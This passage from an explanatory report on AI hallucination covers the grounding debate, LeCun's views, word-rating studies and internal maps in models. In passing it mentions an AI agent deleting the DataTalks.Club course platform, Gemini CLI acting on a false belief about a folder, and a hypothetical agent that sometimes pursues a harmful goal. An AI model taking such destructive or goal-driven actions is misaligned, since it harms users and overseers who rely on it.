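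The opposite problem arises with rare failures, which the measure can count as incoherent even when they are all the same. If a model answers correctly in 90% of runs and gives the same wrong answer in the other 10%, the squared-error version of the measure gives a total error of 0.2 and a squared bias of 0.02, so 90% of the error counts as incoherent. An agent that behaved well nine times out of ten and competently pursued the same harmful goal the tenth time would look incoherent too.

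The researchers also acknowledge that their tasks had well-specified objectives. They expect that if developers accidentally rewarded the wrong behaviour, bias would dominate as models became more capable. Their results therefore weaken the case that capable models will drift into coherent wrong goals by themselves, but provide little evidence about models whose training teaches such goals.

The split between bias and variance helps more directly in deciding what to check. When the researchers averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, but bias didn't change. Asking five copies of a model therefore won't correct a false belief they all share. Averaging is also impractical for many actions, such as launching a missile, because an agent can't take them several times and average the results.

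### Four years without a catastrophe

Nobody has traced a catastrophe to an AI hallucination, although chatbots have given people billions of answers, many of them false, since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. This is good evidence that an ordinary false answer has a tiny chance of causing mass harm. People usually ignore it, correct it or suffer a limited loss.

The record is much weaker evidence about agents with dangerous powers, because few existed for most of those four years. Four years would be a short test even if conditions had been constant. If catastrophes happened at random at an average rate of three every four years, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in four years. At the usual 95% confidence level, the record therefore rules out only rates higher than that. A rate of one catastrophe every 20 years would be alarming, but almost impossible to detect in four years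 of data.

Close calls and smaller accidents provide more information, because they happen more often and show which checks failed. They are useful only if investigators publish what they find. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry into Minab in late October 2026, so outsiders could not check what Maven had displayed about the school or whether a language model had added anything to it.

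## Why is the lack of a body and senses blamed for hallucination?

One popular explanation for hallucination, that language models have no body or senses, borrows from an older debate about meaning. Since 1980, philosophers and cognitive scientists have argued over whether a machine that only rearranges symbols could mean anything by them. Even if it couldn't, that alone wouldn't show that the machine will say false things.

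### From the Chinese room to the octopus

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle imagined sitting in a room with English instructions for answering messages in Chinese. When someone passes in a sheet of characters, he matches their shapes against the instructions and passes other characters out. The instructions are so good that people outside take him for a Chinese speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. A computer running a program also matches shapes according to rules, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding. The thought experiment assumes that the answers are as good as a native speaker's, so it can't explain why a machine would give bad ones.

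In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad framed this as a problem about symbols themselves. Someone who knows no language and tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese would find that each definition leads only to more words to look up. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that Harnad was asking how symbols could have meaning, whether or not the system understood anything. He also applied the problem only to the AI of his day, which followed explicit rules for handling symbols, and he thought it could be solved by tying a first set of words to the senses and defining the rest from those. For example, a child who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a sentence what a zebra is.

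Emily Bender and Alexander Koller applied the worry to language models in 2020. In their story, two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable and becomes very good at predicting how each person will reply, though it has never seen the islands. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It copes with small talk, but then the other person writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice. Bender and Koller concluded that training on the form of language alone "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning" (quoted in Pavlick 2023, *Symbols and grounding in large language models*). They defined meaning as the link between a text and what its writer wants to communicate.

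Unlike Searle in his room, the octopus fails when asked for help with a bear, and a reply that merely sounds like the missing friend comes close to hallucination. But the octopus had read only two people's messages, while a current model has read plenty of advice about bears and can repeat it. A person who had never heard of bears couldn't help either, but could ask what a bear is.

Harnad (2025) returned to the subject in *Language writ large*, which presents a dialogue with ChatGPT, then running GPT-4. In it he distinguishes two versions of the Turing test. The usual version requires a machine to converse so well that nobody can tell it from a person. The harder one also requires it to act in the world as a person does, with its words tied to what it can see and handle. Searle's argument works only against the usual version. A man can carry out a chatbot's program by hand, but he can't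 become a robot that way because seeing and grasping need actual sensors and limbs.

ChatGPT has no such connection to the world, and Harnad denies that it understands anything. But he is surprised by how well it performs, and says nobody understands how it does so. He suspects that regularities in language itself help, because the people who wrote its training text had already connected their words to things. He is therefore trying to explain why a system without senses gets so much right, which is nearly the opposite of explaining why it hallucinates.

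### The step from meaning to truth

To blame hallucination on the lack of a body, someone has to add premises about truth. A full version of the argument could run as follows:

1. A language model learns only from text.
2. Text contains both true and false descriptions of the world, often in the same style.
3. A system can tell a true description from a merely plausible one only by comparing it with the world.
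4. Comparing a description with the world requires senses, and perhaps a body.
5. A language model therefore cannot tell the plausible from the true.
6. A system that answers questions without being able to tell the two apart will state some falsehoods as fact.
7. Language models therefore hallucinate because they lack senses and a body.

The first premise holds for text-only models but is out of date for models that also train on images. The second is hard to dispute. The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth. The sixth is incomplete because an unsure system can decline to answer.

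In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) explicitly attribute hallucination to a lack of grounding. They write that a model without grounding "cannot distinguish between statistically plausible patterns and genuinely true claims". In their example, a model might write that the Eiffel Tower is in Berlin if the prompt or some odd training text made that sentence probable. "Paris" and "Berlin" are both just tokens to the model, and it cannot look at the world to check which is right. They call hallucinations a systematic consequence of the design, which people can manage but never eradicate.

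Their formal analysis compares two ways of getting from a question *h* to a set of claims. A well-informed person consults reliable texts and interprets them, which gives the set *P*_human(*h*). A model receives a prompt and produces an output, and a person interprets the output, which gives *P*_AI(*h*). The answer is sound if

*P*_AI(*h*) ⊆ *P*_human(*h*)

and any claim in the model's set that is missing from the person's set is a hallucination. Suppose someone asks what photosynthesis needs, and the texts support light, carbon dioxide and water. The answer "light and carbon dioxide" is incomplete but sound. The answer "light, carbon dioxide and soil" contains a hallucination.

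This definition doesn't require senses. Floridi and colleagues include an arrow in their diagram for a person's direct experience of the world, but they acknowledge that it plays no part in their analysis of hallucination, where the standard for a good answer comes from reading. Their list of the stages at which a model's answer can go wrong includes the choice of training data, ambiguous prompts and random sampling, but not the lack of experience. They also describe a system that meets the criterion by checking its output against more text, in a store of human documents.

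The definition also allows a model to avoid hallucination by refusing to answer. Floridi and colleagues represent a refusal as the empty set, which is a subset of every set, so a refusal always counts as sound. A model that refused whenever it was unsure could hallucinate much less without gaining any senses, and one that always refused would never hallucinate. The claim that nobody can eradicate hallucination therefore also needs a reason why models must answer.

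Floridi and colleagues don't expect cameras or robot arms to help much. They argue that a digital image is itself a representation, so a model that links the word "Paris" to a pattern of pixels has only linked two representations. They think real grounding takes the kind of experience that people have. Their argument could therefore hold even if a model with a camera hallucinated as often as one without, but no experiment with cameras could confirm it. Human eyes also send signals to the brain, so Floridi and colleagues need to explain why those signals can provide grounding and a camera's can't. They acknowledge that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently sophisticated connection between sensors and movement could provide grounding.

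A second version of the step draws on the philosopher Martin Heidegger. In *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue that people understand things from within a life, with a past, a future and things they care about, whereas a model's tokens relate only to other tokens. They imagine telling a model that Aristotle learned about the motion of the heavens from Galileo, then asking how this influenced Aristotle's philosophy. The model may describe the influence in detail, although Aristotle died nearly 1,900 years before Galileo was born.

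Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that the leading models are less likely to fall for this particular question. They also observe that a model accepting the false story often gives the right dates when asked directly. That counts against their explanation, because the model has the facts that refute the story but fails to use them. People also learn about the gap in time between Aristotle and Galileo from books rather than by perceiving it. The architecture must always produce another token, which Ackermann and Emanuilov take to mean that it can't abstain, but the next few tokens can be "I don't know".

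### Tennis, toddlers and theorems

In a Communications of the ACM article, Anandkumar blamed hallucination only partly on models' lack of physical grounding. She also blamed the incentive to produce plausible text, which has nothing to do with senses. Her tennis example shows a real limitation, but a person who has read about tennis and can't play it can still describe it without saying anything false.

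Her remedies don't involve a body either. She and her colleagues at Caltech train models on detailed physical data, such as data on clouds and soil, and try to make the models' answers obey the laws of physics. So she seems to use "physical grounding" to mean better data about the physical world more than a robot's experience of it. She has also developed LeanDojo, a toolkit that connects language models to the proof checker Lean, which can verify every step a model proposes. This prevents some hallucinations in mathematics without giving the model a body or senses.

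Yann LeCun, who won a 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and now chairs AMI Labs, thinks text contains too little information to provide an understanding of the world. In slides from April, LeCun (2026) compares the training data of a typical language model with what a child has seen. The model trains on about 30 trillion tokens, or 90 trillion bytes, which would take a person 400,000 years to read at nine hours a day. A four-year-old's optic nerves have carried about 110 trillion bytes over about 16,000 waking hours.

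By this count the child has received only about a fifth more data than the model, so the comparison doesn't show that there is too little text. It would be better to argue that the child receives a different kind of data. A child watches cups fall and doors swing thousands of times, and people rarely write such things down. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports LeCun's claim that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online.

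Bytes are a poor measure of knowledge because one moment of vision is usually almost identical to the next. Children born blind receive none of the visual data LeCun counts, yet Pavlick cites research which found that their language developed largely as it does in sighted children. These children still hear, touch and move, so the research shows only that children with a body and other senses can learn language without sight.

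LeCun accepts that language models are very good at some things. At an event in Seoul in October, he said that predicting the next word works well for code and mathematics (Nam, 2026, *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model*). He argued that most real-world information is much less predictable than language. He also said that models capture the knowledge in text, images and video but lack a reliable grasp of physical cause and effect (Jo, 2026, *Yann LeCun sees Korea edge in AI’s shift to physical world*). His evidence was that AI can prove theorems, while robots still struggle with chores that a 10-year-old can do without training.

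This is good evidence that skill with language doesn't bring skill with objects. It is weaker evidence about false statements, because a robot that fails to load a dishwasher isn't making a statement. At the same event, LeCun made the broader claim that, outside mathematics and software, today's AI only replays knowledge that people have built up (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, in Korean). Even if that is true, a faithful replay would be accurate wherever the original knowledge was. The claim would explain why a model discovers little, but it wouldn't explain why a model makes up facts such as a person's birthday.

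The exception for code and mathematics also has another explanation. A model has no more physical contact with numbers than with anything else, but developers can use a program to check its answers in mathematics and coding, both during training and afterwards. They can't do that for most other subjects. The pattern LeCun describes is what we would expect if models were reliable where something tests their output, whether through senses or by other means.

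### Can words reach the world through text?

Several philosophers and computer scientists argue that a language model can be connected to the world without perceiving it. They are mostly defending the view that a model's words refer to things, so they don't answer the argument about hallucination directly. But if they are right, the senses are not the only link to the world, which casts doubt on the fourth premise.

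*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) summarises two conditions that Coelho Mollo and Millière set for referential grounding. An internal state must carry information about something in the world, and it must have been selected for doing so. The second condition matters because it makes error possible. A car's fuel gauge can be wrong because its function is to track the fuel. A tree's rings also carry information, about the tree's age, but that isn't their function, so a missing ring is not a mistake.

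Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback can meet both conditions. If people reward answers partly for fitting the facts, training will favour internal states that track those facts, and tracking them becomes the states' function. This requires neither a body nor images. Having them is not enough either, since a model could learn which pictures go with which captions without any of its states acquiring that function. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that the models understand anything or have a conception of truth.

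Even if this is correct, a model can be grounded without being truthful, just as a broken fuel gauge still represents the fuel level but gets it wrong. The same kind of training that Coelho Mollo and Millière credit with grounding can also fail to stop models from guessing, or even encourage it. Naboulsi compared open models and found that invented citations were far more common after post-training, so if post-training grounded those models, it didn't make their citations more truthful.

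Floridi and colleagues object that any such link is borrowed, because the model only detects patterns in texts by people who had contact with the world. Pavlick had already pointed out that people borrow most of their links too. Almost no reader of Pavlick's article has met her grandmother, Jean Pavlick, or seen a picture of her. Readers can still talk about Jean after seeing her name in the article, because its author knows her. A model that reads text written by people could be part of the same chain. Some theories don't require a chain. People understand the phrase "the first baby born on 1 July 2037" through its connections to other words, although it doesn't refer to anyone yet.

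Pavlick claims only that informed people can disagree about how much meaning depends on grounding, not that either theory is correct. The grandmother example is also relevant to truth, because if the article had misprinted her name, readers would have learned the wrong one and had no way to notice. Even though people have bodies, on most subjects they depend on other people's words just as a model does.

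Rhee accepts that reference can pass through text, as when people talk about Napoleon or electrons without having perceived them, but thinks this leaves out how a model uses that link. The word "Paris" alone doesn't settle whether someone means the city in France or the one in Texas. Rhee proposes that a "referential profile", a structured set of descriptions, inferences and uses, picks something out in context. People build their profiles partly from perception and memory. A language model has neither, but training can turn the traces of human profiles in text into stable numerical relations. Rhee calls the result a derivative form of reference and cites, as indirect evidence, research that found features for particular entities inside models.

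On this account, some hallucinations could come from mixing profiles. A model asked about a little-known chemist might add a prize that went to a physicist of the same name. The model's words would still refer, but the claim would be false. Carefully comparing the two biographies would correct the mistake, and giving the model a camera would not help.

### Testing the step

Text-only models rarely get capital cities wrong, even when a false answer is very plausible, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia." But they often get strangers' birthdays wrong. The argument predicts that a model without senses will have trouble telling the plausible from the true in both cases, because it has no more contact with capital cities than with strangers. The lack of senses therefore can't explain why models do better on capitals. How often a fact appears in the training text explains it much better.

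The lack of a body also can't explain why GPT-5-mini gave only about a third as many false answers as o4-mini on SimpleQA. Neither model has a body, and GPT-5-mini has no sense that o4-mini lacks. GPT-5-mini gave fewer false answers because it declined far more questions. The lack of a body could still be one reason why the models give any false answers at all.

Most people admit that they don't know a stranger's birthday, even though they couldn't learn it by sight or touch. They have a habit of reporting their own ignorance that language models lack. Anyone who blames hallucination on the lack of a body would need to show that this habit depends on having one.

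A toddler who reaches for a cup that isn't there finds out immediately, and years of such surprises may teach people that their beliefs can be wrong. A system that has only read text has had no such physical experience. This is the most persuasive argument that having a body helps a system admit what it doesn't know, and it would apply even to facts the senses can't check, such as birthdays.

But models get feedback on their predictions too. Pre-training compares each prediction with the actual next token in the text, trillions of times over. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after this stage, so that kind of calibration doesn't require a body. Feedback does seem to matter, but it can come from text, a proof checker or a human grader.

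Having a body doesn't guarantee that a speaker will admit ignorance either. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows long-term alcohol abuse, may describe events that never happened and believe what they are saying, even though their eyes and hands can work normally. Their memory and their ability to check it have failed, which is why "confabulation", the term for this symptom, is an apt word for the errors of language models.

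The argument's third premise is also too strong. Somebody has to observe the world, but whoever answers a question can rely on written reports of what others observed. Historians can't visit the past, but they can compare documents by people who couldn't have copied one another, and if the documents agree, the event probably happened. Training on a vast amount of text can pick up some of this agreement, because a true statement about a well-known subject usually fits many others, while a random falsehood clashes with them. Comparing texts fails when thousands of people have repeated the same error. For decades, many books claimed that the Great Wall of China was visible from the Moon. It took astronauts to settle the matter, but once they reported that they couldn't see it, everyone else could learn the truth by reading.

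### Errors that senses could prevent

A text-only model can't reliably answer some questions, because nobody has written down the answer or because it changes too fast for a written record to stay accurate. For example, a model asked whether the stove in a particular kitchen is on can only guess or decline to answer. The table compares such questions with ones that a body and senses would not help answer.

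| Question | What would settle it | Would senses or a body help? |
|---|---|---|
| Is this stove on? | Looking at it | Yes |
| Will these boxes fall if someone pulls out the bottom one? | Seeing and handling them, or measuring and calculating | Yes |
| How tightly can a hand hold this egg? | Feeling it | Yes |
| Does this folder exist on the computer? | A command that lists the folders | No |
| Did Aristotle learn from Galileo? | Comparing their dates | No |
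| What is the capital of Australia? | A reference book | No |
| Does this step of a proof follow? | A proof checker | No |
| When is a stranger's unpublished birthday? | Asking someone who knows | No |

The folder error is the hardest case to reconcile with the claim that contact with the world requires senses. Gemini CLI acted on a mistake about its surroundings, as a blindfolded person might walk into a table, but a single text command would have corrected it. An agent whose surroundings are a computer can therefore be in contact with them through text alone.

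LeCun's own standard allows for this. He told the audience in Seoul that a system acting in "the real world or the digital world" must be able to predict the results of its actions. The agent that deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform failed to do that. A camera would not have helped, because the agent needed to work out that the command would delete everything on a list, and to check what was on the list.

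The argument has merit for the stove, the boxes and the egg. A model can learn from text that eggs break easily, but how much pressure a particular egg can take depends on its shell and on the hand that holds it. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes LeCun as calling language models "completely useless" on real signals such as data from industrial sensors. That is too strong as a general claim, because software can turn some sensor readings into text that a model handles well. But a written summary of a touch or a moving scene leaves out a great deal, which may include the details that determine whether the egg breaks.

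Sensors prevent an error only if the system uses their data and interprets it correctly. The operators at Three Mile Island could see the control panel but still wrongly took a light to mean that a valve had closed. Satellite images showed a painted sports field at the school in Minab, but the outdated label stayed in the database. A robot could have a clear view of a stove that is on and still report that it was off, because stoves are usually off.

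The usual tests of hallucination include few physical questions like these. Looking around a room would answer few, if any, of the questions in AA-Omniscience or SimpleQA. The high error rates on these tests are therefore poor evidence that models need bodies. We also can't infer much from them about how often a model would be wrong in a household robot, which would constantly have to answer questions about things like stoves and eggs.

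## What do models learn about the physical world from text alone?

A text-only model has no way to detect whether a particular stove is on, but its training text includes a great deal about stoves by people who have cooked on them and burned their fingers. Researchers have tried to measure how much of this knowledge models learn. Some compare models' judgements about words with people's, and others look inside models for maps and similar records of the world. They have found that models learn a surprising amount about the physical world from text, with gaps in what they learn about movement, colour and texture.

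### Ratings of senses and movements

To measure how people connect words with their bodies, psychologists ask them to rate words. In the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated words from 0 to 5 for how strongly they experience each concept through six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions with five parts of the body. The Glasgow norms cover other features, such as how pleasant, exciting, large or easy to imagine something is.

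In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues gave these rating tasks to four models from 2023, using about 4,442 words that appear in both sets. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also trained on images. The first prompts produced replies that the models had no body, so the researchers asked how humans experience each word.

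A correlation of 1 means a model ranks the words exactly as people do, and 0 means the two rankings are unrelated. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.93 for pleasantness, 0.91 for how easy something is to imagine, 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for actions with the hand or arm. The decline isn't perfectly even, since the correlation for excitement was only 0.64. The table shows the number of features on which a model showed no clear sign of agreeing with individual people less than they agreed with each other.

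| Model | Features that name no sense or movement | Senses | Movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 of 7 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |
| PaLM | 2 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

Comparing models with individual people matters because people disagree about these ratings, especially for movement. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) asked people to rate words in sentences. One person's ratings correlated with the average of everyone else's at about 0.64 for the senses and 0.47 for actions. A model's low correlation with people's movement ratings could therefore be partly noise, but noise can't explain why three of the four models fell short of people on every movement.

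A second analysis found a different pattern of decline. It tested whether a model's ratings put "pasta" nearer to "noodles" than to "roses", as people's ratings do. For OpenAI's two models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the other features, but about 0.21 lower for movements. For Google's two models, it was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and movements.

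Training on images seemed to help models with features related to sight. In people's ratings, for example, how easy something is to imagine correlates closely with how strongly they experience it by sight (0.69), but hardly at all with how strongly they experience it by taste (0.01). GPT-4 tended to improve more on GPT-3.5 for features more closely linked to sight. The strength of this link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement between the two OpenAI models, and about 26% between Google's.

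We might expect a better model of any kind to improve across the board, so the pattern is reasonable evidence that images contributed. But GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI hasn't disclosed. Xu, Peng and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4. They cite this to show that newer models still perform poorly on the senses and movement, but DeepSeek-V3 was trained only on text, so images can't be essential for reaching GPT-4's level.

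### Ratings and free lists

A model that can rate a word for emotion when asked may not mention emotion unprompted. In *The Grounding Gap* (2026), Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou tested 21 models on both tasks. The models first listed four things that come to mind for each of 293 abstract nouns. The instructions gave "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example answer for "sympathy".

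Another language model then sorted the answers into four categories: senses and movement, emotions and other inner states, social life, and associations with other words. For each category, the researchers compared how its share of the answers varied across nouns in models and in people. The best model's average correlation with people was about 0.38, while the researchers estimated that two groups of people would correlate at 0.97. In a second listing experiment, with other words and categories, the figures were 0.37 for the best models and 0.92 for people.

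In the rating task, the models scored 751 nouns on 14 scales, such as colour, emotion and morality. They came much closer to people.

| | Listing freely | Rating on request |
|---|---|---|
| Best model's correlation with people | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| Estimated human ceiling | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| Do larger models do better? | No | Yes |

The tasks' different word sets don't explain the gap, because on the 93 words they shared, models reached 78% of the human ceiling when rating and 32% when listing. Models listed more word associations and fewer inner states than people did. About 26% of people's answers were word associations and 33% were inner states, compared with 41% and 23% for Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do.

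The researchers suspect that more text alone won't close this gap, because larger models did no better at listing. They also compared two small base models with their post-trained versions, using the same prompt, and found that the base models' lists were closer to people's. Qwen3-8B scored 0.45 before post-training and 0.36 after it, and Gemma 3 4B scored 0.41 and 0.37. Neither version of a model has a body, so something about post-training must have made the lists less human, and the lack of a body can't be the whole explanation for the gap. The comparison is imperfect because base models need several worked examples to follow the task, and the examples can influence what they list.

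The vision-language versions of Qwen3 did no better than the text-only ones. Their correlations for free lists were lower by 0.02 at the 4B size and 0.10 at the 8B size. For ratings, the text-only models scored 0.51 and 0.70, and the vision-language models 0.46 and 0.52. Chlapanis and colleagues caution that the two versions may also differ in their training data, objectives and post-training, so the results suggest but can't show that images made the models worse. GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 suggest the opposite, but that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of images either.

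### How much a text-only model can recover

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3 70B, a text-only base model, descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and asked for the word each one described. With 24 examples in the prompt, the model was right about 89% of the time.

They then used the vectors that the model formed from these descriptions to predict people's ratings of familiar things, such as how fast various animals are. On 48 of 52 scales, the predictions correlated with people's ratings at above 0.5. The median correlation was 0.82, compared with 0.95 between two halves of the human group. A model can evidently learn from text that a cheetah is fast for an animal but only medium-sized.

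The same vectors did less well on a task in which people saw pictures of three objects and chose the odd one out. They predicted the choice 52% of the time. Guessing would be right 33% of the time, and disagreement among people limits any method to about 68%. The errors were worst where people had relied on colour or texture.

Further training brings out some sensory information that a model already has but doesn't show in its word ratings. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini on human ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. The similarity between its pattern of ratings and people's rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch words instead raised it to 0.58 on the English test. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet similarity for movement ratings also rose,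 from 0.11 to 0.35.

One example is the word "shouter", which the trained model correctly rated high for hearing and for actions with the mouth. Ratings of other words can't teach a model what a shouter does, so it must have known that already and learned from the training how to turn that knowledge into a rating. Ratings for taste improved less, from 0.36 to 0.56, probably because most words score near zero for taste and give the model little to learn from.

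GPT-4o-mini isn't a clean test of text alone, since it also accepts images. But before the extra training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, so it wasn't using anything it had learned from images to rate words as people do.

Text-only training data also reflects sensory experience, because people with senses wrote it. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the four-model study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply language itself embeds what people see and feel.

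### Colour without sight

People blind from birth also learn about colour mostly from what others say, and their knowledge of visual words can be very good. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* cites research in which blind and sighted adults judged the similarity of words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" almost identically.

Blind people's knowledge of the colours of particular things is patchier. According to *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation*, blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of natural kinds, such as bananas, and of objects whose colour has a function, such as stop signs, than about those of other manufactured objects. A blind person can work out why every stop sign should have the same bright colour, but has to be told the colour of a friend's mug because it follows no pattern.

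Xu, Zhang and colleagues see a parallel with their text-only model, whose largest gaps were in colour, followed by texture and shape. They suggest that such information may be hard to learn from language, or missing from it. The way models categorise colours also seems to depend partly on the language they are using. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* found that GPT-4 sorted the same colour codes into different categories in Russian and in English.

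Blind people may rely on language more than sighted people do. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* reanalysed a word-recognition experiment. Blind participants responded faster to words with many close neighbours in meaning, and this effect was stronger than in sighted participants. Closeness in meaning was measured from how words occur together in text.

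People born blind can learn a lot about colour without sight, but a neural network might not be able to learn as much from the same words. Blind people can also touch, hear and move, and their brains may have extra capacity for learning from words. A 2021 review, *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, notes that in people born blind, the part of the brain that normally handles vision also responds to language.

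### Matching people and being right

Many people wrongly believe that bats are blind, so a model that rated bats' eyesight accurately would match those people's ratings less closely than a model that rated it as very poor. Other ratings, such as how strongly "justice" involves the torso, have no right answer beyond what people report.

Free lists have even less to do with truth. Someone who answers "sympathy" with "hug" is no more correct than someone who answers with "compassion". The correlation of 0.38 in *The Grounding Gap* therefore measures how closely models' associations match people's, not how often models are wrong.

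Ratings of single words also leave out context. Trott and Bergen found that when people rate an ambiguous word by itself, they seem to have its most common meaning in mind, such as a wooden table rather than a table of data. A model could match people's rating for "table" and still confuse the two meanings in a sentence.

None of these studies measured hallucination, so they can't show whether a model with more human-like ratings would state fewer falsehoods. One result from Wu and colleagues suggests that giving human-like ratings and getting facts right are partly separate abilities. When they trained another version of GPT-4o-mini on multiple-choice questions about perception, which have right answers, its ratings barely improved.

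### Maps inside models

Games and street maps allow a stricter test, because every position and every legal move is known. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on records of the board game Othello. The records listed moves such as "E6" but didn't give the rules or describe the board. The model's best version made legal moves 99.99% of the time, according to *Representation in large language models* (2025). When the researchers retrained it without a quarter of the possible games, it still made legal moves 99.98% of the time on a test that included those games, so it can't simply have memorised which move follows which.

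Li and colleagues could also read the position of the discs from the network's internal activity. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing an unseen onlooker call out legal moves, then finding that the onlooker has laid out seeds to match the board exactly. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), Yuan and Søgaard repeated the experiment with seven language models and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy.

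Looking inside the network is important because legal moves alone can be weak evidence of what a model has learned. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a Connect Four variant in which players drop discs into seven columns until the grid is full. If the grid has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time because the columns are hardly ever full.

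In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that a simple formula could estimate a place's latitude and longitude from the activity of Llama 2 as it processed the place's name. The formula accounted for about 90% of the variation in location. A similar formula for when historical figures died accounted for about 80% of the variation. Gurnee and Tegmark saw this as evidence that models learn more than "superficial statistics", although reading information from a network has its own pitfalls.

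Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the test with much simpler word vectors. Each word has one fixed vector, computed from the words that often occur near it, and no network processes the name. These vectors accounted for 50–59% of the variation in location and 42–57% of the variation in year of death. The vectors for eastern places were closer to those for British spellings such as "organising", while the vectors for western places were closer to those for American universities. Vectors for specific Wikipedia articles, which avoid confusion between places with the same name, accounted for 79% of the variation in location.

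Llama 2 was still more precise. Half of its estimates were within about 760 km of the right place, compared with about 2,450 km for the article vectors. But much of its advantage over the simple word vectors came from putting places in the right country. When Barenholtz fitted the formula without one continent and tested it on that continent, every method did worse than always guessing the average position. A formula fitted to a true map should have worked on the new continent too.

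Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain why word statistics produce such layouts. Let *P*ᵢ be how often word *i* occurs and *P*ᵢⱼ how often words *i* and *j* occur near each other. They found that for words such as months, approximately,

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ × *C*(distance between *i* and *j*)

where *C* is a function that depends only on how far apart the two months are. January therefore goes with March about as often as June goes with August, after allowing for how common each word is. They prove that, under this condition, the two largest components of the vector for month *m* are proportional to cos(2π*m*/12) and sin(2π*m*/12). These are the coordinates of 12 equally spaced points on a circle, and language models do arrange the months in a circle.

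The circle remained even when the researchers removed every sentence that mentioned two months, because many other words also vary with the seasons. If "snow" often occurs near both "January" and "February", it links the two months even if they never appear in the same sentence. Word statistics and knowledge of the world are therefore less opposed than the debate suggests, since the statistics reflect the seasons of the world people write about.

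### The taxi that lost its place

In a well-known example of a model failing to learn an accurate map, Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi routes through Manhattan, written as lists of turns such as "N" and "NE". The models' next turns were valid almost 100% of the time, and their routes usually reached the destination. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map that these routes implied, it included impossible streets that crossed above others. Detours also made the models much worse at navigating. They concluded that the models were very far from having learned the real map.

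That conclusion now looks wrong for the model trained on random routes. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined that model's internal activity. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect from this activity when the taxi was there, with at least 90% accuracy. They also edited the activity to "move" the taxi to another intersection. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the turn that led from the new position to the destination. When they inserted a random intersection instead, it chose that turn only 8% of the time.

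The model had a good map but sometimes lost track of where it was. It stored thousands of intersections in overlapping patterns of activity, so when the signal for the right intersection was weak, the model could mistake it for another. This often did no harm, because intersections with the same legal turns had similar patterns. But when the model was far from the destination on a long trip, which was rare in training, the signal was even weaker, and the model made turns that were impossible at its actual location.

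The original criticism fits the models trained on shortest or nearly shortest routes much better than the model trained on random routes. Their activity reliably identified only 13–17% of intersections, and they almost never completed a trip with detours, while the random-route model completed 63% of such trips. All of these models learned only from lists of turns, so the difference must have come largely from which routes the lists described. Random routes cover side streets and wrong turns that an efficient driver would avoid.

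An impossible turn is like an agent's attempt to click a button that doesn't exist, because both rest on a false assumption about the surroundings. The taxi model made this mistake even though it had learned the streets correctly. A driver who lost count of the turns could check a street sign, but the model receives only the start, the destination and the turns so far. Beckmann and colleagues compensated by strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of ordinary test trips without an impossible turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and success on trips with detours rose from 63% to 72%. A camera could provide this kind of correction, as could a line of text naming the intersection, if the model had learned to use it.

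## Why do capable models fail simple questions about everyday situations?

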